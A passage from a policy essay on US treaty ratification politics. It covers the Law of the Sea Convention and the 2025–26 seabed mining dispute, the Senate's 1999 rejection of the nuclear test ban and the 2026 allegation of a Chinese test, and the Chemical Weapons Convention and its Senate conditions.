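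The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Richard Lugar, a Republican who supported the Convention, approved it by 19 votes to 0 in 2004. President George W. Bush urged the Senate to act in 2007, and the committee approved it again, by 17 to 4. The Senate's leaders did not schedule a floor vote either time. John Kerry, the committee's Democratic chairman, tried again in 2012, holding hearings at which six four-star officers testified in favour. By 16 July, 34 Republican senators had declared their opposition, exactly enough to block the treaty if all 100 senators voted. Kerry never brought it to a vote in committee.

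The Convention had unusually strong backing. The navy wanted a written guarantee of passage through foreign straits. Oil companies wanted secure title to the continental shelf beyond 200 miles before they spent billions of dollars drilling there. Even the seabed mining industry, which had once opposed the Convention, now supported it. Lockheed Martin, which held American exploration licences, told senators in 2012 that it could raise the money for a mine only with the legal rights the treaty would give it.

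Opponents mainly argued that the Convention would weaken American sovereignty by giving international bodies power over American resources and disputes. Some of the terms they attacked were outside Part XI, so the 1994 Agreement had not changed them. One such term requires coastal states to pay the Authority a share of the value of oil and gas produced on the continental shelf beyond 200 miles, which the Authority passes on to other countries. Payments begin after five years of production at a site, at 1 percent of the value of each year's output, and rise to 7 percent from the twelfth year. At that rate, a country would owe $700 million a year for a field producing $10 billion of oil annually. Opponents also feared that foreign governments would use the Convention's compulsory courts and arbitration against the United States.

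Supporters replied that joining would increase American control. Rules for distributing the oil payments need consensus in the Council, where the United States would have a seat and could block them. The Convention also lets a state exempt its military activities from compulsory dispute settlement. Only countries that have joined can nominate experts to the commission that reviews claims to the outer continental shelf.

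The opponents had a stronger argument when they said that the United States already had most of what it wanted. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* points out that no foreign country has challenged the existence or breadth of the American 200-mile zone. Supporters warned that customary law can change and that a treaty is more secure. They may be right about the future, but the navy has operated without the treaty for four decades. Putnam's theory predicts that a country in this position will be hard to satisfy, because it loses little by refusing.

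Some of the opposition may never have been about mining. The same Heritage article quotes Reagan's diary for 29 June 1982, which records a decision not to sign the treaty "even without seabed mining provisions". His public statement ten days later gives the opposite impression. His former officials later disagreed about the revised treaty: George Shultz, his Secretary of State, supported it in 2007, while Edwin Meese, his attorney general, and William Clark, his national security adviser, opposed it. Rewriting Part XI could win over people like Shultz, who had objected to specific terms, but not people who objected to the Authority itself, and 34 such senators were enough to block the treaty.

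### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The legal basis is the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as a temporary measure while negotiations on the Convention continued. The Act allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to issue exploration licences and commercial mining permits to American companies (Environmental Law Institute, *DSHMRA 101*, 2026).

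The White House consulted The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, when designing its licensing plan, according to The Maritime Executive's *ISA chief warns that unlicensed deep sea mining ores will be hard to sell*. The firm's American subsidiary applied for a mining permit five days after the order. The subsidiary wants to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a Pacific region with large fields of nodules.

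Progress has been slower than the announcements suggest. NOAA has issued only four exploration licences under the Act and no commercial permits. In July 2026 NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* still listed only two active licences, both dating from 1984 and now held by Lockheed Martin. NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company can apply for a licence and a permit together. In May it certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, which allowed an environmental review to begin. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September because NOAA had not released the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

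The company expects a decision on its application to mine by mid-December 2026. Hupp (2026), in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*, reports that this decision covers only certification and would start the final environmental review. The government sold two seabed leases on 19 November, but in American waters near American Samoa, where the Convention would leave mining to the United States anyway. Wieffering (2026), in *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*, describes three lawsuits against the sale. A federal court has since halted the Pacific plans under the Endangered Species Act, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law* (2026).

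Within a week of the order, Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, argued in *Statement on the US Executive Order* (2025) that no state may mine the international seabed outside the Convention's system, even if it never ratified the Convention. Eos reported that China and Russia, which generally support seabed mining, had already condemned The Metals Company's plan.

A treaty does not normally bind a state that has not joined it, so Carvalho's claim depends on the ban having become customary law. The United States can answer that it has treated seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas since the 1980 Act, and that a state is exempt from a custom if it objected consistently while the custom was forming. But the United States also voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind, and it signed the 1994 Agreement.

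The Authority has not finished its own mining rules. Carvalho hoped for progress on them by the end of 2025, but the Council delayed them again at its July 2026 meeting, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Dozens of countries want a pause or a ban on seabed mining. A company that wants to start soon therefore has a reason to prefer an American permit. The Metals Company is pursuing applications under both systems.

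The Authority cannot stop an American ship from mining, but its members can make the ore harder to sell. Carvalho pointed out that parties to the Convention have a duty not to recognise rights over minerals mined outside its rules. Japan, a party since 1996, may be the first to have to decide how to apply this duty. The Metals Company is considering using a Japanese plant to process its first nodules, Hupp reports, and Japan's government plans to pay up to half the cost of adapting it.

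## The ban on nuclear tests and the dispute over detecting small explosions

Unlike the Moon Agreement and the seabed rules, which covered mining that nobody was yet doing, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear tests, which states had already carried out more than 2,000 times. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and China announced its last test in 1996, so ratifying the treaty would mainly make their existing halt to testing permanent. Neither has ratified it. American senators doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests or detect cheating by other countries. Doubts about detection returned in 2026, when the US government accused China of a secret test.

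### What the treaty forbids

Earlier treaties restricted testing without ending it. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, so the nuclear powers moved them underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the limit took effect only in 1990. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

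The 1996 treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Parties must also prevent such explosions on their territory and may not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The ban covers explosions of any size and has no end date.

The test-ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all take the phrase to mean a test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases enough neutrons to keep other atoms splitting, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). This reading still allows laboratories to compress plutonium with chemical explosives if the reaction dies out. The United States has carried out 34 of these "subcritical" tests since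 1992, each releasing nuclear energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from the Berlin research institute SWP.

Critics see the missing definition as a flaw. Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, warned that other countries might not share the American reading. The five powers' shared understanding partly addresses this concern, but inspectors would still have trouble telling a reaction that barely sustains itself from one that falls just short.

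China at first wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, which its negotiators said might one day help with large engineering projects. Other governments replied that a country could learn much the same things from a peaceful explosion as from a weapons test. In June 1996, with almost no support for the exception, China accepted a ban on peaceful explosions that it described as temporary. Under Article VIII, a review conference can reconsider the ban ten years after the treaty takes effect, but it can begin the process of allowing peaceful explosions only if the parties agree by consensus.

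This clause covers future use, like the one on lunar mining, but it leaves much less uncertain because the ban stays in place unless every party agrees to relax it. China probably gave up little of practical value, since it had no civilian programme that depended on nuclear explosions.

### The 44 named states and India's objection

The 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect are those that took part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a rule that would cover India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those countries remained free to test.

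India asked to be left off the list. It had long supported a test ban, but it objected that this one set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the five powers had also settled much of the treaty's scope and verification among themselves, leaving other governments trying to influence the preamble.

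India argued that the list interfered with its right to decide for itself. Being on it would also expose India to pressure from every state that wanted the treaty. In August 1996 India blocked consensus at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

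Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, according to Robert Floyd (2026), who heads the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The holdouts are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations also mistakenly lists Indonesia, which ratified in February 2012.

The rule is hard to satisfy even when every state is likely to ratify. If each of the 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10 percent (0.95^44). In practice their decisions are connected. Some holdouts have tied their ratification to that of the United States, so an American refusal gives other governments a reason to wait.

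### How the Senate came to vote

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that he would hold no hearings until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change (the Kyoto Protocol). The administration did little to press the Senate to act. It gave priority to expanding NATO, and then impeachment and the war over Kosovo took up its time, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*.

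In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter calling for hearings on the treaty. In September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business. The Democrats did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, and James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence, had been quietly lobbying undecided Republicans. According to Kyl, 34 senators had agreed by 14 September to oppose the treaty, enough to deny it a two-thirds majority.

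Democratic leaders met the president's national security adviser on 22 September and decided to propose a resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They thought the Republicans were unlikely to respond with an immediate vote. A week later Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered one, with ten hours of debate. The Democrats bargained for a little more time and accepted on 1 October because they feared that the treaty would otherwise not come up again until the middle of 2001 or later.

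The schedule allowed 18 hours of debate and bypassed the Foreign Relations Committee. The White House contrasted this with the time the Senate had spent on three earlier nuclear treaties. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

| Treaty | Main subject | Days of committee hearings | Time on the Senate floor |
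|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | 8 | 18 days |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 23 | 9 days |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 19 | 5 days |
| Test ban | Nuclear explosions | 3 | 18 hours allotted |

The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, the most closely watched witnesses, testified on 7 October. Senators wanted to know whether testing could be replaced by "stockpile stewardship", a programme that used computer simulations, laboratory experiments and data from past tests to check that weapons still worked. It cost $4.5 billion a year. The directors warned that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that they could not guarantee success.

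Carl Levin, a Democrat who supported the treaty, then pressed them on whether they would accept the programme as a substitute for tests. All three said they would, on conditions that included enough money and a way out of the treaty. One of them, Bruce Tarter of the Livermore laboratory, added that judging the treaty itself was the senators' job. The way out was Safeguard F, the administration's commitment that the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a weapon essential to deterrence.

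The next day the directors issued a joint statement saying they were "confident" that a fully supported programme could maintain the deterrent. The Congressional Record (1999) shows that both sides cited the directors. Jeff Sessions, a Republican, stressed that they worked for the president and had endorsed the substitute only after much pressing. Joseph Biden, a Democrat, read out their answers and pointed out that parts of the programme were already working. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, replied that the full programme might be 20 years away.

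By then the supporters knew they would lose. Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators said they would prefer one. But changing the agreed schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and Helms, Kyl and a few others refused. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present". This left the treaty 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Four Republicans supported it, and no Democrat voted against it.

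### Poor politics or a bad treaty

Daryl Kimball, who had campaigned for the treaty and now directs the Arms Control Association, blamed the defeat on partisanship, senators' unfamiliarity with the subject and Clinton's failure to run a sustained campaign. Senator Kyl wrote in a newspaper article, *The Real Story*, that the Senate had turned down a bad treaty because it would have weakened the American deterrent and nobody could verify or enforce it. He rejected the search for hidden motives. Terry Deibel's *The Death of a Treaty* (Foreign Affairs, 2002) argues that sincere objections and skilful organising by a small group of opponents both mattered.

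The timing counts against one part of Kimball's case. If Kyl's count is right, the opponents had the 34 votes they needed more than two weeks before the two parties agreed on the short schedule, so the rushed debate may have increased the margin but did not create the blocking minority. Spring also points out that the treaty's own supporters had demanded quick action.

Kimball is more persuasive about the two years before the vote, when opponents lobbied moderate Republicans and the White House mostly did not. Richard Lugar, a Republican who usually supported arms control but voted against this treaty, complained on the Senate floor that many of his colleagues knew little about it. Partisanship cannot fully explain the vote either, since much the same Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

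The two men also disagreed about whether the arsenal needed testing. Kyl wrote that a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed tests to fix problems that arose after deployment. Kimball replied that the figure came from an outdated 1987 report. He cited a 1996 study by the three laboratories, which found that nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of about 830 defects in American weapons. Technicians had found the rest mainly by taking weapons apart and inspecting them.

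Kyl's figure counts designs, including new ones that turned out not to work properly, while Kimball's counts individual defects. Even if tests seldom find worn parts, they may still be valuable for proving new designs. Kimball's evidence is therefore more reassuring for a country that plans to keep its old, proven weapons, as the United States mostly has, than for one that wants new ones.

Later evidence mostly favours Kimball on this point. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the United States was better able to maintain its weapons without testing than experts had expected ten years earlier. Some doubts remained, and a Heritage Foundation panel discussed them in Robinson, Foster and Scheber's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2012). One panel member, Paul Robinson, had testified in 1999 as director of the Sandia laboratory. Kyl's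 other objection, that small tests could escape detection, has held up better.

### How to detect a test, and how to hide one

The CTBTO runs a worldwide network called the International Monitoring System, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified by February 2026. It uses four kinds of sensor:

- Seismic stations record waves travelling through the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.
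- Infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

An underground explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, blocks of rock usually slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but the comparison is less reliable when the signal is weak or only one station records it clearly.

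The CTBTO's monitoring network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, according to Floyd's *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). The network detected all six of North Korea's tests, and Floyd has used its data to rebut rumours that two tremors in Iran in 2024 were nuclear tests, Rudaw reported. Near known test sites, seismologists can sometimes detect explosions of a few tons or less by comparing new signals with old ones, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

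A state can try to hide a test by setting off the device in the middle of a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The blast spreads through the cavity before it reaches the walls, so less of its energy passes into the ground. If the cavity is big enough, the walls spring back instead of cracking or crumbling, and enlarging it further does not weaken the seismic signal.

The National Academies committee put the greatest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock. A hidden explosion's apparent size is its real size divided by this factor. A 300-ton explosion would therefore look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons in harder rock, or about 4 tons in salt. These figures are all far below the network's 500-ton threshold.

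Digging the cavity is a large job. According to the National Research Council, a 1-kiloton explosion a kilometre down in salt needs a cavity with a radius of about 25 metres. The volume required is proportional to the yield, so a 300-ton explosion would need a cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. Workers would have to remove nearly 20,000 cubic metres of salt without attracting attention.

The tester must also correctly predict the size of the explosion. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly produced an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada test site, according to Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

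In 1999 the secretary of defence and senior generals made too broad a claim when they told the Senate that tests too small to detect would not be militarily significant. The National Academies committee thought that explosions below 100 tons could help a state check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield bombs, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it improve its designs.

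### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide them and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

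Floyd said the same day that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, after reporters asked about a specific minute, he said it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart near Lop Nur, China's test site. Both were far smaller than a 500-ton explosion, and he said the data could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, because a sensor can record a tremor that is too weak to identify.

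Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, was much more certain. He said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had recorded the magnitude 2.75 event.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar when the evidence comes from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said a nuclear explosion producing this signal would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tons of TNT. If it was set off in a large cavity, the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

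SWP leans further towards the American view, although it accepts that the evidence is inconclusive. It suggests that the first signal was a hidden explosion and the second was the cavity collapsing. It multiplies the State Department's estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get a real size of 200 to 400 tons. It argues that an explosion that large was probably nuclear, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller.

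The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate of 200 to 400 tons holds only if China used a cavity, which is part of what the estimate is meant to prove. If China did not use one, the signal fits an explosion of about 10 tons, which could have been chemical. The collapse theory also requires both events to have happened in the same place, but the coordinates Floyd published for them are about 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates for such weak signals can be far off, so the distance does not rule the theory out, but it does make the double signal weaker evidence than SWP suggests.

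Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But they noted that China could have used another part of the site, or that a test in the tunnels might have left nothing visible.

The US government may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether it did. Based on public evidence, there was probably an explosion at or near the test site, but nobody has shown that it was nuclear.

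### Inspections that cannot begin

The treaty provides for on-site inspections in disputes like this one. If 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council agreed, inspectors could search for radioactive gas, listen for aftershocks and drill underground. CTBTO staff rehearsed an inspection in Jordan in 2014. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires China, the United States and the other seven holdouts to ratify it.

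Doubts about detecting small tests are a reason to refuse the treaty, but refusing it prevents the inspections that would be the best way to investigate such tests. Inspections cannot begin until all 44 listed states ratify the treaty. American ratification in 1999 would not have started them, because 15 other ratifications were still needed. Senators were therefore weighing an immediate restriction on their own country against inspections that India or North Korea could put off indefinitely.

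Inspections would not have resolved every doubt either. The treaty limits each one to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction. A single inspection could not cover both of the places Floyd reported, so inspectors would first need a better idea of where to look.

The monitoring network already operates, but only provisionally. A US government report quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* said that China had often blocked data from the stations on its territory.

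Countries could adopt some checks before the treaty takes effect. In October 2026 Kimball urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, as campaigners had proposed in 2005. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits and an agreed definition of a test. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

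The United States is also trying to improve detection on its own. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to study the signals of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the suspicions about China.

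### A moratorium without the treaty

Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. Russian leaders said they were mirroring the American position, a justification made possible by the Senate's vote against ratification in 1999. The decision, made during the war in Ukraine, was probably also a warning to the West. Russia remains a signatory, with the limited duty that signing carries.

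President Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any test, soon denied that there were plans for nuclear explosions. The United States had not conducted a nuclear explosion by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. SWP estimates that the country could carry out a basic test within six to ten months of a decision, but that a test with full scientific instruments would take two to three years to prepare.

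The dispute over Lop Nur affects this decision because, as SWP notes, the American moratorium has an exception that would allow testing to resume if another country tests. Under the treaty, an accusation could lead to an inspection, but without it, a president can justify testing with evidence that no outside body has confirmed.

Still, the major powers have not openly tested since 1996, partly because the United States benefits from the restraint. It conducted 1,054 tests before stopping, compared with 45 for China, and it has the most advanced programme for studying weapons without explosions. If everyone resumed testing, China would learn more from each test than the United States would. The same imbalance gives China a motive to test secretly.

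The moratorium therefore holds partly because each government judges that open testing would do it more harm than good. North Korea judged differently and tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

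## Chemical weapons inspections accepted, biological weapons inspections refused

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention two years before it rejected the test ban. The convention lets international inspectors into private factories as well as military bases. In 2001 the United States refused a similar inspection system for biological weapons, although the system's drafters had borrowed much of its design from the chemical convention. The country had already renounced both kinds of weapon, so neither decision was meant to protect an arsenal. George W. Bush had replaced Bill Clinton as president between the two decisions, which explains part of the difference. But American officials had doubted biological inspections well before Bush took office, mainly because germ weapons are much easier to hide than chemical ones.

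### How the chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Its parties must declare any chemical weapons they hold and destroy them under inspection. They must also open parts of their chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, because many ingredients of these weapons are dual-use, meaning they have both permitted and forbidden uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink.

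The convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have the fewest civilian uses and face the strictest rules, while plants that make unlisted organic chemicals face the lightest checks. The figures below come from *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a defence of the biological protocol published by the University of Bradford.

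| Type of site | Sites open to inspection worldwide, 1998 | Length of a visit | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapon agents and their closest ingredients | 24 | As long as required | None |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial use | 119 | 96 hours | Two per site |
| Schedule 3: ingredients that industry makes in bulk | 329 | 24 hours | Two per site, with a national ceiling |
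| Other organic chemical plants | 3,314 | 24 hours | Two per site, with a national ceiling |

Each country's annual limit is three inspections plus 5 percent of the number of its sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 200 ordinary plants would therefore receive at most 13 inspections of them a year. The 1998 figures leave out American companies because the United States did not declare its chemical industry until 2000.

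A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it. Under the test ban, an inspection cannot start until that treaty's own council votes for it.

Governments accepted this because of managed access, a set of rules that let the inspected site shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and it can have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show them in some other way that nothing forbidden is inside.

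Suppose a company makes a pesticide with a secret catalyst. Its staff could cover the control panel that shows temperatures and flow rates, and the inspectors could set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains a nerve agent or its ingredients. The inspectors could then check for chemical weapons without learning how the company makes the pesticide. Britain rehearsed such visits at its own military sites in the late 1980s, before negotiators finished the convention's text. But no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so the evidence that managed access works comes from rehearsals and routine visits, not from inspections of a suspected violator.

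### Why the convention had strong American support

The United States was going to destroy its chemical weapons anyway. Tucker notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Congress ordered the destruction of the main stockpile in November 1985, and in May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical weapons entirely, even for retaliation, once the convention took effect. Joining would therefore oblige other countries to do what the United States had already decided to do.

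The Heritage Foundation's critique, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, objected that it made no sense for America to give up its chemical weapons while other nations kept theirs. That objection applied as much to the decisions of 1985 and 1991 as to the treaty. Refusing to ratify would not have preserved the American stockpile unless Congress also reversed its own law.

Chemical companies supported the convention too. Their trade association had advised the negotiators on inspection rules and helped test them at working plants. In 1996 the heads of 53 large chemical companies warned that staying out could endanger the industry's position as the world's preferred supplier. The convention limits members' trade in listed chemicals with non-members, and many in the industry put the possible loss at $600 million a year. That was about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but the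 loss would have fallen on a small number of well-organised firms.

Senator John Kerry said on 23 April 1997 that the convention would affect about 2,000 American facilities (Congressional Record, 1997). About 1,800 of them would only fill in short forms, and inspectors would probably visit the other 200. He put the American share of the inspection costs at about $20 million a year, compared with the $75 million the country was spending each year to store its chemical weapons.

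James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, replied that the main trade association represented only 192 companies, while the treaty would affect between 3,000 and 8,000. He suggested that large firms might welcome strict rules because small competitors would find them harder to meet. Inhofe had a point about the association's limited membership, but his total combined companies that would be inspected with those that would only have to submit a form.

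The treaty also had a deadline. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary did so at the end of October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the executive council and no Americans among the inspectors. Senators who opposed the test ban two years later faced no such deadline, because that treaty could not take effect without American ratification.

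### Helms and the 33 conditions

Clinton had sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. After Helms took over the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, he held the convention back to gain support for an unrelated plan to abolish three foreign affairs agencies. The committee approved it in April 1996, and the Senate planned to vote that September.

On 11 September 1996 Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, wrote to Trent Lott, the majority leader. He asked whether American intelligence could detect violations, whether the treaty would really eliminate chemical weapons, and whether it would be truly global. The administration no longer had the votes and asked for a postponement. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) includes a chapter titled "Bungling a No-Brainer". The phrase fits, because a treaty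 that two Republican administrations had helped to negotiate nearly failed in a Republican Senate.

Helms held new hearings in April 1997, at which three former defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger, opposed the treaty. A fourth, Dick Cheney, wrote in a letter that parts of the treaty threatened to make it "worse than having no treaty at all". He was worried about Articles X and XI, which encourage parties to share protective equipment and to trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. He thought countries such as Iran would use these articles to acquire technology for weapons.

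That month Clinton agreed to merge two of the agencies into the State Department, which gave Helms much of what he wanted. The treaty then reached the Senate floor with 33 conditions attached. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 of them. The other five became known as "killer" conditions because they would have prevented the president from ratifying:

- Russia had to ratify first.
- Countries suspected of having chemical weapons, such as North Korea and Syria, also had to ratify first.
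- The United States had to bar inspectors from countries that supported terrorism.
- Negotiators had to remove or rewrite Articles X and XI.
- The president had to certify that American intelligence could detect violations with high confidence.

Clinton could not have met these demands in five days, and some of them depended on hostile governments. Supporters needed only a simple majority to remove each condition, and they removed all five.

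Dole announced his support on 23 April, saying that the agreed conditions met his concerns. Clinton promised Lott in writing that the United States would withdraw if other countries used Articles X and XI to spread chemical weapons, and Lott voted for the treaty. On 24 April the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour, but the treaty would have failed if eight of these senators had voted against it.

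Inhofe had told the Senate that he seriously doubted Russia or China would ratify. China ratified on 25 April, the same day as the United States, and Russia followed in November. American ratification may not explain either decision, but it removed one excuse for staying out.

### What the conditions cost the treaty

Many of the 28 conditions only required the president to report to Congress or repeated the Senate's view of its own powers, but others weakened the inspections. The most damaging was probably Condition 18, which bars samples collected in the United States from being sent to a laboratory abroad, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Samples matter most when inspectors suspect that a government is lying, and a clean result from a laboratory in that government's own country will persuade few of its accusers. Any other party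 to the treaty could now ask for the same exemption.

Condition 28 requires a search warrant when the owner of a site refuses entry. For a challenge inspection, it must be a criminal warrant, which could delay an inspection that depends on speed. The condition answered the objection that inspections could violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Condition 26 protects the military's right to use riot-control agents such as tear gas in peacekeeping and some other operations. The treaty forbids their use "as a method of warfare", so the Arms Control Association described these uses as a grey area.

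In Condition 22, the Senate also capped the regular American contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Other conditions require the government to withhold half its dues in certain disputes. A party that falls too far behind on its dues loses its vote in the OPCW. The Senate tried to avoid this by declaring that a refusal by Congress to pay would be beyond the government's control.

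Congress went further in 1998, when it passed a law to carry out the treaty that lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Pearson and colleagues wrote that the Senate's conditions weakened the treaty.

They were right that the limits on inspections in the United States would weaken the treaty, but most governments suspected other countries of cheating, so the limits did less damage than the precedent they set for others. In return, the treaty covered the world's second-largest declared stockpile, after Russia's. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023.

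Two conditions affected later negotiations. Condition 7 required the president to certify that the treaty did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls. In Condition 25, the Senate declared that it intended to consider any militarily significant limit on American arms only as a treaty. This was meant to discourage presidents from using executive agreements that need just a majority in both houses.

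### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first agreement to ban an entire class of weapons. It took effect in 1975 and had 189 parties by mid-2025 (CBW Events, 2025). But it has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult that party or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out near one of its military facilities in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had worked on offensive weapons there.

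This admission, and the discovery of Iraq's programme, increased support for inspections. The United States had blocked negotiations on them in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify the ban. The Clinton administration shared that doubt but concluded that a weaker system might still deter some violations by making biological work more open. Talks on a protocol began in 1995 under rules that required consensus.

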